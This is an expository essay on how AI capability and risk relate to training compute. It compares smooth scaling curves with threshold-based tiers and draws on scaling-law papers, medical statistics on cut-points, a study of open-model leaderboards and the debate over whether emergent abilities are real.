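# Modelling AI capability against scale: smooth curves, thresholds and tiers

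## Training compute, capability scores and two ways to relate them

AI models have generally become more capable as developers trained them on a larger scale, and much AI forecasting and regulation relies on a model of that relationship. One common approach is to fit a continuous curve that predicts capability or risk for any amount of training, as research on "scaling laws" mostly does. Another is to set thresholds on the scale, sort AI systems into tiers, and treat every system in a tier alike. Laws and company safety policies mostly use tiers, because a rule has to start applying somewhere. The two approaches can give different results for the same systems.

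### Measuring the scale of training

A language model is a mathematical function that predicts the next token, a short piece of text. Its behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, which training adjusts little by little to improve the model's predictions on a huge body of text. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOPs. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers.

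For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains the factor of six. To process one token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, so two operations. The "backward pass", which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many operations, so four more.

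For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, C is 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The formula leaves out some computation, such as the extra computation needed to relate each token to the others in a long passage. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which run only some of their parameters on each token, N should count only the parameters that run. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) puts the training compute of Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, at 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula gives 5.04 × 10^23, about an eighth less. An error of that size hardly matters on a chart that spans many powers of ten, but it could matter a lot for a system very close to a legal compute threshold.

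Charts of compute nearly always use a logarithmic axis, on which each tenfold step takes up the same width, because the values span such a wide range. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, estimated GPT-3 (2020) at 3 × 10^23 FLOP and Gemini Ultra (2023) at 5 × 10^25. On an ordinary axis long enough for Gemini Ultra, GPT-3 would sit in the first one percent, with every earlier model crowded near zero. A logarithmic axis also turns growth by a constant yearly factor into a straight line, but it can make large differences look small. The 70-billion-parameter example lies at 24.8 on this axis, only a fifth of a step below 10^25, yet reaching 10^25 would take almost 60% more compute.

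Developers of the largest models no longer publish their training compute, so some studies plot capability scores against release date instead. A trend over time combines growth in compute with better algorithms, better data and everything else that changed. "Effective compute" is meant to capture some of these other changes by counting more efficient training methods as extra compute.

### The power law for loss

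Training directly reduces the model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token. The loss for a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was one half, the loss is 0.69; if it was one tenth, the loss is 2.30.

Over wide ranges of compute, loss tends to follow a power law:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

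In the equation L(C) = E + A·C^(−a), L(C) is the loss at training compute C, and A and a are positive constants. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute because text is partly unpredictable. A sets how far above the floor the curve lies, and a sets how fast the loss approaches the floor as compute grows. Subtracting E and taking logarithms gives log(L − E) = log A − a·log C, so on a chart with two logarithmic axes the loss above the floor falls along a straight line with slope −a.

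Kaplan and colleagues fitted a version without the floor and found an exponent of about 0.05 for compute. A tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so each 11% cut in loss takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

Hoffmann and colleagues added a floor, E, and separated compute into parameters, N, and training data, D, writing the loss as E + A/N^α + B/D^β. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too little data. With a fixed compute budget, more parameters mean less data. If the developer always picks the best split, the loss above E is again a power law in compute, with exponent a = αβ/(α + β).

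The two teams disagreed about the best split. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times as much data, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both equally, by about 3.2 times each. Hoffmann's team tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens, and Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tests. Loss therefore depends on how compute is split as well as on the total. L(C) is a curve for models that split their compute well, and a badly balanced model lies above it.

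"Law" is too strong a word here. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes these relationships as regularities measured over a controlled family of experiments. They hold while the architecture, data mixture and training method stay comparable.

### Why loss does not settle test scores

Most people care less about a model's loss than about what it can do, such as solving a mathematics problem or helping someone break into a computer network. They usually measure these abilities with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The score is often the percentage of correct answers. A law that predicts loss doesn't by itself predict benchmark scores.

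*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains the difficulty for multiple-choice tests. Scoring starts from the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The scorer then discards everything except the listed options, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, takes the most probable option as the model's choice, and awards one point or none. The score therefore depends on the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.10 and the most probable wrong option 0.08, so it gets the point. A larger model gives the same two options 0.15 and 0.20, so it gets no point, even though its loss on the correct answer has improved from 2.30 to 1.90.

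Loss averages over all kinds of text, while a benchmark tests something narrow, so a model's loss can improve without much change in its benchmark score. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points to models with identical loss that differ substantially on tasks. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) assumes, by contrast, that models with equal loss have equal capabilities as long as the training data stay the same. Even if that's right, researchers still have to find out which capabilities go with which loss, because a formula for L(C) doesn't contain that information.

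### The sigmoid and the step model

A test score has a bottom and a top. Someone who guesses on a four-option test gets about 25%, and nobody gets more than 100%. A straight line eventually runs through both limits, so researchers usually fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

S(C) = F + (U − F) / (1 + e^(−k(log₁₀ C − m)))

F is the floor and U is the ceiling, which may be below 100% if some questions are faulty. The midpoint m is the position on the logarithmic axis where the score is halfway between F and U, and k sets the steepness. An invented four-option test has F = 25%, U = 95%, m = 23.5 and k = 2. A model trained with 10^22 FLOP scores 28%, one with 10^23 scores 44%, one with 10^24 scores 76% and one with 10^25 scores 92%. A tenfold increase in compute adds 16 points between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP and 32 points between 10^23 and 10^24, even though the underlying curve is smooth.

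Choosing a sigmoid involves assumptions. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, another 2026 paper, considers the shape reasonable for scores that move from chance level to saturation, but criticises the usual versions as too rigid because they take average loss as their only input and force every task onto the same kind of curve.

An even simpler option, the step model, divides the compute axis at chosen thresholds and predicts the same score for every system in a tier, normally the average of the systems already there. Suppose one tier runs from 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP, with systems spread evenly along the logarithmic axis. Their average score on the invented test is about 73%, so the step model predicts 73% for all of them, although their true scores range from 44% to 92%. Two systems just either side of 10^25 get different predictions, even though their compute and scores are nearly the same.

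The curve has an advantage in this example because I chose a sigmoid as the truth. If capability jumped at some scale and stayed flat on either side, the step model would be right and a gentle curve would blur the jump. A sigmoid with a very large k is effectively a step, and a step model with enough narrow tiers can follow any curve, so in practice the choice depends on how many tiers the data can support and whether the lines between them fall where something actually changes.

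### Found and set thresholds

Some thresholds are empirical claims, which can be false. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) described tasks on which models score near chance up to a "critical threshold of scale" and well above chance beyond it. They called such abilities emergent. They also warned that the scale at which an ability appears isn't fixed, since better training data may lower it.

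Other thresholds come from rules. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models take on extra duties when a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The rule doesn't depend on models changing character at exactly that number. Such a threshold can be badly placed, but it can't be true or false in the way an empirical finding can.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares thresholds based on compute, capability and risk. Compute is easy to measure, and a developer can calculate it before training starts, but it is a very imperfect proxy for risk. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use it as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. Measured capability is a better proxy, and they would let it trigger additional safety measures. Risk, the likelihood and severity of harm, is what everyone ultimately wants to limit. Aviation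 limits it directly, with US guidance allowing a failure that would prevent safe flight no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Koessler and colleagues judged estimates of AI risk far too unreliable for that, and recommended using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that compute thresholds and capability thresholds supplement each other, and so rejects the question of whether capability thresholds are better. I think that's right as far as it goes, but the combination only works if the compute threshold covers the dangerous models, because a small model that falls below it may never be tested for capabilities.

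### Describing, forecasting and deciding

People use these models for different purposes, and success at one doesn't carry over to the next.

A description summarises systems already measured, so the natural test is how closely it fits them. Adding tiers improves the fit or leaves it unchanged, and a step model with a separate tier for each system fits perfectly but is useless for anything else. A forecast concerns systems not yet measured, so the test is the out-of-sample error, which is the error on data that played no part in the fitting. Zhao advises judging a scaling law by how well it predicts held-out runs at the scale relevant to the decisions, however elegant its formula.

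Even with an accurate curve of risk against compute, a regulator deciding where to draw a line must also judge how much worse it is to let a dangerous system through than to burden a harmless one. A compute tier may describe capability poorly, grouping systems with very different abilities, and still be a sensible way to choose which developers must report to a regulator, because compute is known before there is any model to test.

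### Interpolation and extrapolation

Interpolation is prediction inside the range of the data, and extrapolation is prediction outside it. If the measured models used 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP of training compute, a prediction for a model at 10^23 FLOP is interpolation and one for a model at 10^26 FLOP is extrapolation. A prediction for a model at 10^23 FLOP is also extrapolation if that model has a new architecture or much better data than the measured models.

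Interpolation is usually safer than extrapolation because measurements on both sides constrain the curve, while extrapolation relies more on the assumed shape. The invented test's sigmoid has a ceiling of 95% and a midpoint of 23.5. Another sigmoid with the same steepness, but a ceiling of 60% and a midpoint of 23.15, differs from it by less than 0.2 of a percentage point up to 10^22 FLOP, and no realistic set of measurements could tell them apart there. At 10^25 FLOP, the first gives 92% and the second 59%. Small models that score near chance are an even worse basis for extrapolation because, as *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) notes, scores near zero leave no trend to extend. A step model can't forecast any improvement beyond its last threshold, because it predicts the top tier's average however much compute is added.

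Extrapolation can still be useful. Epoch AI tested how well past growth in training compute would have predicted the largest models of 2023. Using only data from before GPT-3, it found that compute grew by a factor of roughly three to seven a year. Growth at those rates from GPT-3 in May 2020 would put the largest model of March 2023 between about 6 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released that month, used 2 × 10^25 FLOP. This is within the predicted range, though the top of that range is more than ten times the bottom.

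## Sorting open models into compute tiers or fitting a curve: a direct comparison

When benchmark scores rise in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, a little algebra gives the price of sorting models into tiers. Suppose each tenfold step in training compute adds b points to the score, and a tier covers w steps, with models spread evenly across it. The step model's prediction, the tier's average, is then the trend's value at the middle of the tier. A model that lies x steps from the middle therefore gets a prediction that is wrong by b·x points. Since x is never more than w/2, the largest error is

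b·w / 2

Forecasters often summarise the typical error as a root-mean-square error: they square every error, average the squares and take the square root. Across a tier of width w, the average of x² is w²/12, so the root-mean-square error is

b·w / √12

or about 0.29·b·w. If scores rise by 20 points per step and each tier is one step wide, the typical error is 5.8 points and the largest is 10. Both double if the tier is twice as wide. A legal tier such as "everything above 10^25 FLOP" has no upper end, so only the test's ceiling limits the error.

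The step model is least accurate near the edges of a tier. Two models 0.1 of a step apart differ by 2 points on the trend, with one using about 26% more compute than the other. If a threshold falls between them, the step model puts them 20 points apart, the difference between the averages of neighbouring tiers. It also gives the same score to two models in the same tier that are 0.9 of a step apart, even though they differ almost eightfold in compute and by 18 points on the trend.

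Narrower tiers shrink all these errors, but they leave fewer models in each tier. Because real models scatter around any trend, an average over fewer models is less certain. Suppose the scatter has a standard deviation of 10 points, and 100 models lie evenly over four tenfold steps. Four tiers hold 25 models each, so each tier's average is uncertain by 10/√25 = 2 points. Combined with the 5.8 points from the width of the tier, this puts the step model typically 6.1 points from the true trend. That distance falls to 3.9 points with ten tiers but rises to 6.3 with forty, because each average then depends on only two or three models.

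A straight line fitted to the same 100 models requires estimating only a slope and a height, and is typically 1.4 points from the trend. Even the best choice of tiers is almost three times as far off. This comparison assumes that the trend is straight.

The difference looks much smaller when the methods predict individual models. These scatter around the trend by 10 points, which affects both methods, and the typical error is 10.1 points for the line and 10.7 for the ten tiers. The two methods can therefore perform almost equally well on real models even if the curve follows the underlying trend much more closely.

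### What medical statistics says about cut-points

Medical researchers have faced the same choice for much longer, and they still often replace a measurement such as blood pressure with a label such as "hypertensive". *Poor handling of continuous predictors in clinical prediction models using logistic regression*, a systematic review, found that 67 of 118 studies had turned at least one continuous predictor into categories, and 56 of those 67 gave no reason.

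Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei (2006), in *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression*, argued that dichotomising a variable, which means splitting it into two groups, usually at the median, is simple but has drawbacks. When a normally distributed measurement is split at the median, its correlation with the resulting "high" or "low" label is √(2/π), or about 0.80. The square of that correlation, 2/π or about 64%, is the share of the information about a weak linear relationship that survives the split. A study of 100 patients with only the labels can therefore detect such a relationship about as well as a study of 64 patients with the full measurements. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, compare the loss to discarding a third of the data.

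They also give an example from patients with primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease. A carefully built model that used bilirubin levels as continuous measurements explained 31% more of the variability than a model that split them at the median.

Using four or five groups instead of two avoids most of the information loss. For a normally distributed predictor, four equal-sized groups keep 86% of the information and five keep 90%. If models lie evenly along the compute axis, the formula for the error inside a tier implies that K equal tiers keep 1 − 1/K² of the variation along a straight trend, which is 75% for two tiers, 94% for four and 96% for five. Altman and Royston also say that the loss can be quite small with four or five groups, but they still prefer to keep the measurement continuous.

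A separate problem arises when researchers look at the outcomes first, since they may try many cut-points and keep the one with the most striking difference between the groups. Part of that difference is luck. Altman and Royston warn that choosing a cut-point this way exaggerates the difference, perhaps considerably, and makes the confidence interval too narrow. Royston and colleagues call the resulting bias serious. With ten independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive would be 40%. Neighbouring cut-points share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

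The remedy is to fix the cut-points without looking at the outcomes, as Altman (1991) had already urged in *Categorising continuous variables*. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, which gives guidance to cancer researchers, also notes that a split at the median or another pre-specified percentile introduces no bias, though it loses information. Similarly, in AI, if someone picks a compute threshold from a chart because the scores look different on either side, the gap between the two tiers will overstate the real change at that point.

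There is a case for categories when data are scarce. *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling*, a paper on coronary care, argues that a continuous model may require more assumptions than a few outcomes can support, and that thresholds based on clinical reasoning can then be a pragmatic compromise. This argument is weaker for compute tiers than it may seem, because a straight line requires estimating only two numbers from the data, the same as two tiers with a fixed boundary, which need one average per tier. Tiers avoid assuming that the trend is straight, but they assume instead that it is flat within each tier. *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms* says that it is incorrect to think of categories as "model-free".

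### A test on thousands of open models

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied the same test to tiers and curves, using real AI models. Their main data came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of benchmark scores for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Developers of these models often publish the number of parameters and training tokens, so researchers can estimate the training compute.

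Most entries on the leaderboard are modified versions of a few well-known base models. Developers take a base model such as Llama 3 8B and train it further (post-training) to follow instructions better or solve more mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues assigned each version the training compute of its base model, so all versions of Llama 3 8B have the same position on the compute axis, although their scores can differ a lot.

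Because of this variation, the researchers asked what score is attainable at a given compute, which they defined as the 98th percentile, the score that 98% of models at that compute do not exceed. They called the resulting line a capability boundary. The single best score can mislead because it may come from one unusual model. One version of Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 0.83 on the reasoning benchmark BBH, while the next best version of the same base model scored 0.36. Zhang and colleagues didn't investigate that model, but they note that isolated spikes can come from leaked test questions or from training aimed narrowly at the benchmark. The best score also tends to rise when more people submit models, even if the models are no better on average.

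They fitted the boundary in four ways:

- A constant predicts one score for every model and ignores compute.
- Bins are a step model, with one constant for each range of compute.
- The sigmoid has four adjustable numbers.
- The spline is a more flexible curve that can bend in several places but never falls as compute rises.

The bins hold roughly equal numbers of models but have unequal widths on the compute axis. The target is ten bins with at least 30 models in each, and models with identical compute always go in the same bin. Because many models share a base, the procedure produces fewer than ten bins, and the appendix's charts show between five and eight. The bin edges depend only on compute, not on scores, so the step model avoids the bias of choosing a threshold from the outcomes.

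Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard into four periods: everything up to June 2024, then each quarter up to March 2025. They fitted each method on one period and tested it on the next, which gives three pairs of periods. They repeated this for six benchmarks: BBH, IFEval (instruction-following), MATH Level 5 (the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark), GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MUSR (multi-step reasoning) and MMLU-Pro (knowledge across many subjects).

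### How to score a predicted percentile

An ordinary error measure doesn't suit a 98th percentile, because nearly every model should lie below the prediction. Zhang and colleagues used the pinball loss, which penalises misses on the two sides unequally. Let r be a model's score minus the predicted boundary, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss for that model is

0.98·r if the model is above the boundary, and 0.02·|r| if it is below.

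A model 0.10 above the boundary adds 0.098 to the loss, while a model 0.10 below adds only 0.002. This weighting puts the boundary at the 98th percentile. Suppose 98 of 100 models are below the boundary and 2 are above. Raising the boundary by a tiny amount d increases the loss by 98 × 0.02·d = 1.96·d and reduces it by 2 × 0.98·d = 1.96·d. These changes cancel, so the average loss is lowest when 2% of the models are above the boundary. Zhang and colleagues used a slightly smoothed version of this formula, which is easier for a computer to minimise.

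Even a perfect boundary has a positive pinball loss. If models lie 0.20 below it on average, they contribute about 0.004 each, and no method can remove that. Comparing how much each method improves on the constant therefore makes more sense than comparing the raw losses.

Calibration error measures how far the share of models at or below the boundary is from the intended 98%. Zhang and colleagues sorted the models into compute bins and calculated the error in each bin. If 94 of 100 models in a bin are at or below the boundary, the calibration error there is 4 percentage points.

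A method can do well on pinball loss and poorly on calibration, or the reverse. *Beyond Pinball Loss* proves in its appendix that for any perfectly calibrated set of percentile predictions on a finite dataset, another set exists with a lower pinball loss and worse calibration.

### Bins come close on loss but not on calibration

These are the average results over the six benchmarks and three pairs of periods. "Same period" means the data used for the fit, and "next period" means the out-of-sample test.

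| Method | Pinball loss (× 10⁻³), same period | Pinball loss (× 10⁻³), next period | Calibration error (points), same period | Calibration error (points), next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5.35 | 6.23 | 4.12 | 3.60 |
| Bins | 4.01 | 5.00 | 1.66 | 2.81 |
| Sigmoid | 4.08 | 4.93 | 1.84 | 2.21 |
| Spline | 4.00 | 4.92 | 1.83 | 2.41 |

Bins reduce next-period pinball loss by 1.23 units relative to the constant, and the sigmoid reduces it by 1.30. A step model with a handful of tiers therefore gets about 95% of the sigmoid's gain. The spline improves on the sigmoid by only 0.01, so its extra flexibility barely helps.

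Calibration separates the methods more clearly. Bins reduce next-period calibration error by 0.79 points relative to the constant, and the sigmoid reduces it by 1.39, so bins get only 57% of the sigmoid's gain. The sigmoid is also better calibrated than the spline. Bins are nearly as good as a curve for estimating roughly how high scores can go at a given compute, but the sigmoid is the better choice for anyone who relies on the 98% figure at a particular level of compute.

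None of the methods is very well calibrated on new models, though. The target is for 2% of models in each bin to be above the boundary. A boundary that is too high can miss this target by at most 2 percentage points, because the share can't be less than zero. Every method's average error is more than 2 points, so each method has at least one bin where more than 4% of new models are above the boundary.

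The same-period columns, which test each fit on its own data, show why out-of-sample tests matter. Bins beat the sigmoid on both measures there but do worse on both for the next period's models. Their calibration error rises by 1.15 points between the two periods, compared with 0.37 for the sigmoid. The same-period test favours bins because it measures calibration in the same bins whose constants were fitted separately. Each constant also depends on only the best few models in its bin. In a bin of 100 models, only two should lie above the 98th percentile, so a couple of unusual models can shift the estimate. The sigmoid is steadier because it is fitted across the whole range of compute at once.

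The arrangement of the data helps explain the near-tie on pinball loss. Only about 25 base models appear ten times or more in any one of the four periods, and one of them, Llama 3 8B, accounts for 197 models in early 2025. The data therefore form a few tall columns at fixed values of compute, and five to eight bins can separate many of them. A curve would have more chances to show its advantage if models were spread continuously along the compute axis. The large scatter within each column, which comes from differences in post-training, also hides some of that advantage.

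The effect of compute also depends on the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on an older version of the leaderboard and found that, by the third of four periods, extra compute brought little or no gain on any benchmark except MMLU, a broad knowledge test. They took this as a strong sign that the tests were too old or that their questions had leaked into training data. When b is close to zero, tiers lose almost nothing, because there is hardly any trend to capture. So when a step model and a curve fit about equally well, the result may reflect the benchmark more than the two methods.

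### Compute levels that the test left out

Zhang and colleagues restricted the out-of-sample test to levels of compute that appeared in both periods. The methods therefore had to forecast later models but never had to extrapolate to more compute, so we can't tell from the results which would do best for a model with ten times more compute than any in the data. Leaving out such models probably helps the bins, whose prediction stays flat beyond the last edge, although a sigmoid with the wrong ceiling could also miss badly. Forecasts within one model family, where developers keep the training recipe fixed, are a fairer test of extrapolation.

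There is less evidence on frontier models, the most capable models available at a given time. Zhang and colleagues fitted a sigmoid and a spline to GPQA Diamond scores of frontier models with known compute, and the two curves were largely alike. They did not report bins for that comparison. On MATH Level 5 and a mock version of AIME, a mathematics competition, frontier scores showed no pattern of improvement with compute, so a sigmoid has no advantage over a constant there.

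The boundary also describes the best post-trained models, so it may be a poor forecast for any particular one. Among base models, Zhang and colleagues often found that a model with more compute scored below one with less. The upper edge of the post-trained models rose far more consistently with compute. A developer with a compute budget can use the boundary as a target for a competitive post-training effort, but the budget does not guarantee that score.

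Bins were useful for choosing which models to test. Running thousands of models through six benchmarks is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues designed a procedure that picks a subset. It favours models that reduce the uncertainty in the sigmoid, with a bonus for covering every compute bin. With about 20% of the full evaluation budget, it recovered nearly the same boundaries, and 5% was enough for GPQA and MUSR. The bins also helped locate the sigmoid's largest errors, which were in a few bins at middle and high compute. Neither use requires the assumption that models within a bin are alike.

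### Drift in mathematics scores

Boundaries for BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR transferred well from one period to the next. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, too many new models beat the old boundary, most clearly between the first two periods. Post-training raises scores most on these two benchmarks, which is a likely reason for the drift. The compute axis counts only the base model's training, so better post-training methods raise scores without changing the models' positions on the axis.

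The researchers then tested about 2,400 more open models that were not on the leaderboard, many of them released after it closed in March 2025. The old boundaries still held as upper limits on most benchmarks, with MATH Level 5 again the main exception. Scores there rose mostly among high-compute models, with little sign of a general rise among smaller ones. The curve therefore became steeper as well as higher, and the larger b increased the error inside each tier.

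To estimate how far the boundary had moved, Zhang and colleagues fitted another model, which predicts the attainable score from an AI model's parameter count and release date. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the attainable score rose from 0.03 at the earliest date in the data to 0.94 at the latest on MATH Level 5, and from 0.15 to 0.52 on MMLU-Pro. These are fitted values, not the scores of two actual systems, but the rise on MATH Level 5 is far too large to attribute to the details of the fit.

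Part of that rise may still come from compute. The estimate holds the number of parameters constant, but developers can train a model of the same size on much more text. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, a model with 13 billion parameters takes 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP to train on 2 trillion tokens and ten times as much, 1.6 × 10^24, on 20 trillion. The figures of 0.03 and 0.94 therefore reflect both more training data and better methods. The drift at constant compute could be much smaller, but the compute boundary fails on later models, so the drift is not zero.

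Leaked test questions could also account for some of the rise. Zhang and colleagues tested for this on AIME 2025 by checking whether models released after the exam scored higher on it than their results on an older mathematics benchmark would predict. Among 90 models, they found a small shift in that direction, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.15), and they could not rule out modest contamination. They tested frontier models on a different exam, so their result doesn't settle the question for open models on MATH Level 5.

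Whatever its causes, the change of 91 percentage points is far larger than the 10-point maximum error in the example of a one-step tier with a slope of 20. Size tiers and a smooth curve fitted to the earliest data would both have predicted about 3% for models of this size. Finer tiers or a more flexible curve would not have helped, because something other than size changed. A forecaster has to include time as a variable or refit the tiers or curve as new systems appear.

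Zhang and colleagues suggest using the calibration check as a warning that a boundary is out of date. About two of every 100 new models should be above the boundary. If the models were independent, eight or more would be above it in only about one in a thousand such samples, so a count of eight would be strong evidence that the boundary had moved. But models on the leaderboard are often versions of the same base model, and one successful post-training recipe can raise many of their scores at once. A forecaster would need to see the excess across several base models before concluding that the whole boundary had shifted.

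## Abilities that seem to appear suddenly with scale

If an ability is absent below some scale and present above it, a smooth curve fitted to small models will predict larger ones poorly. In 2022, Wei and colleagues argued that language models have many such emergent abilities, and that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models' scores. If they are right, some thresholds are real features of AI systems, and a step model may describe them better than a smooth curve. If the jumps instead come from how researchers score tests, a smooth curve fitted to a better score would be enough.

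### Two jumps in the early data

One example is an arithmetic test with three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several powers of ten of training compute, until the version with 13 billion parameters, trained with 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, did much better. Addition and subtraction with four or five digits required the largest version, trained with 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. In LaMDA, a family of Google models, scores on the first test stayed near zero until about 10^23 FLOP, roughly four times the compute at which GPT-3's scores rose.

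Word in Context, another of the tests, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing scores 50%. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models, at up to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, did no better than that when the prompt contained one worked example. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's architecture was the problem and suggested training a model of similar size with a different one. Google's PaLM then beat chance at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP without that change. A forecast based on GPT-3's flat scores, or on its developers' explanation, would therefore have been wrong about PaLM.

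These amounts of compute apply only to particular model families, though. On 14 of the more than 200 language tests in BIG-Bench, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA and GPT-3 models with more than twice as many parameters, and more compute, did not. Wei and colleagues suspect that PaLM benefited from differences in architecture and from training data with more code and more languages. For these tests, a compute threshold set just above the largest GPT-3 model would have wrongly predicted that this PaLM model could not beat chance.

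### How all-or-nothing scoring hides progress

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that such jumps may come mainly from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10, which is 3% for p = 0.7, 35% for p = 0.9 and 90% for p = 0.99. Over the same range, the expected number of wrong tokens falls from 3 to 1 to 0.1, so counting wrong tokens shows progress throughout.

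The link to scale goes through the loss. Write ℓ for the model's average loss on the tokens of the answer. Because loss is the negative logarithm of probability, p is about e^(−ℓ), and the chance of getting all n tokens right is

p^n = e^(−nℓ)

Here is an invented example in which the answer has ten tokens and ℓ halves with every tenfold step in compute.

| Tenfold steps | Loss per token | Tokens right | Wrong tokens out of ten | Whole answers right |
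|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 67% | 3.3 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 3 | 0.10 | 90% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.5 | 61% |

The number of wrong tokens falls from the first step, but the share of answers that are entirely correct barely changes at first, then rises by more than 20 percentage points per step.

That climb is still fairly gentle. Accuracy depends only on the product nℓ, so a longer answer moves the rise to the right on a logarithmic compute axis without making it steeper. To match the accuracy of a one-token answer, a ten-token answer needs a tenth of the loss per token, which in this example takes another 3.3 tenfold increases in compute. The rise is steepest where nℓ = 1 and accuracy is 37%, and even there accuracy increases by only about 26 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. A faster fall in loss would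 make the rise steeper, but compounding by itself produces a long flat stretch followed by a gradual climb.

Schaeffer and colleagues give two further reasons why gradual improvement looks sudden. First, small tests often record a low success rate as zero. A model that gets 0.03% of answers right will score zero on a 100-question test about 97% of the time. Second, charts contain few large models. The GPT-3 versions available to the researchers had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The last two differ by a factor of 26, so a gradual rise between them looks like a single jump.

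Accuracy on multiple-choice questions really is discontinuous. If a model's probability for the right answer to a two-option question rises from 0.49 to 0.51, its score on that question jumps from zero to one. The Brier score, where lower is better, changes smoothly. In its simplest form, it is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right option, so the same rise in probability lowers it only from 0.26 to 0.24.

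### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues ran the GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, with two worked examples in each prompt. When the answers had four or five digits, accuracy appeared to jump as model size increased. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer, and the scores improved steadily with model size. This is their best evidence, because only the scoring changed. When they added more test questions, they found that even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^n predicts.

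"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used results from BIG-Bench because most other models with reported jumps couldn't be queried. It calculated an "emergence score" for every combination of task, scoring rule and model family. The score is the gap between the best and worst result, divided by a typical change between neighbouring model sizes, so it is high when one change is much bigger than the rest. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. In a separate list of jumps that Wei had identified by hand, exact string match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92%.

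The 92% figure alone doesn't show that the two metrics cause the jumps. If most BIG-Bench tasks use those metrics, most jumps would appear under them anyway, so the figure needs to be compared with how often BIG-Bench uses them. LaMDA's public outputs allowed a more direct test. On tasks where LaMDA's performance jumped under the multiple-choice grade, the jump disappeared under the Brier score.

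Some jumps could also be due to chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, which makes about 88,000 combinations (Schaeffer and colleagues say about a million, which looks like a mistake). Among that many charts, a few would show a striking jump by chance.

The researchers also created jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct pictures, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the pictures with an error below a cutoff such as 0.003, the ability to reconstruct pictures seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar result with handwritten characters by giving a point only when a model classified every character in a short sequence correctly. These experiments show that a scoring rule can produce a jump, but not whether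 one produced any particular jump in a language model.

Schaeffer and colleagues added that language models might still have emergent abilities. In comments to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Schaeffer went further, saying that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think the work fully refuted the idea of emergence.

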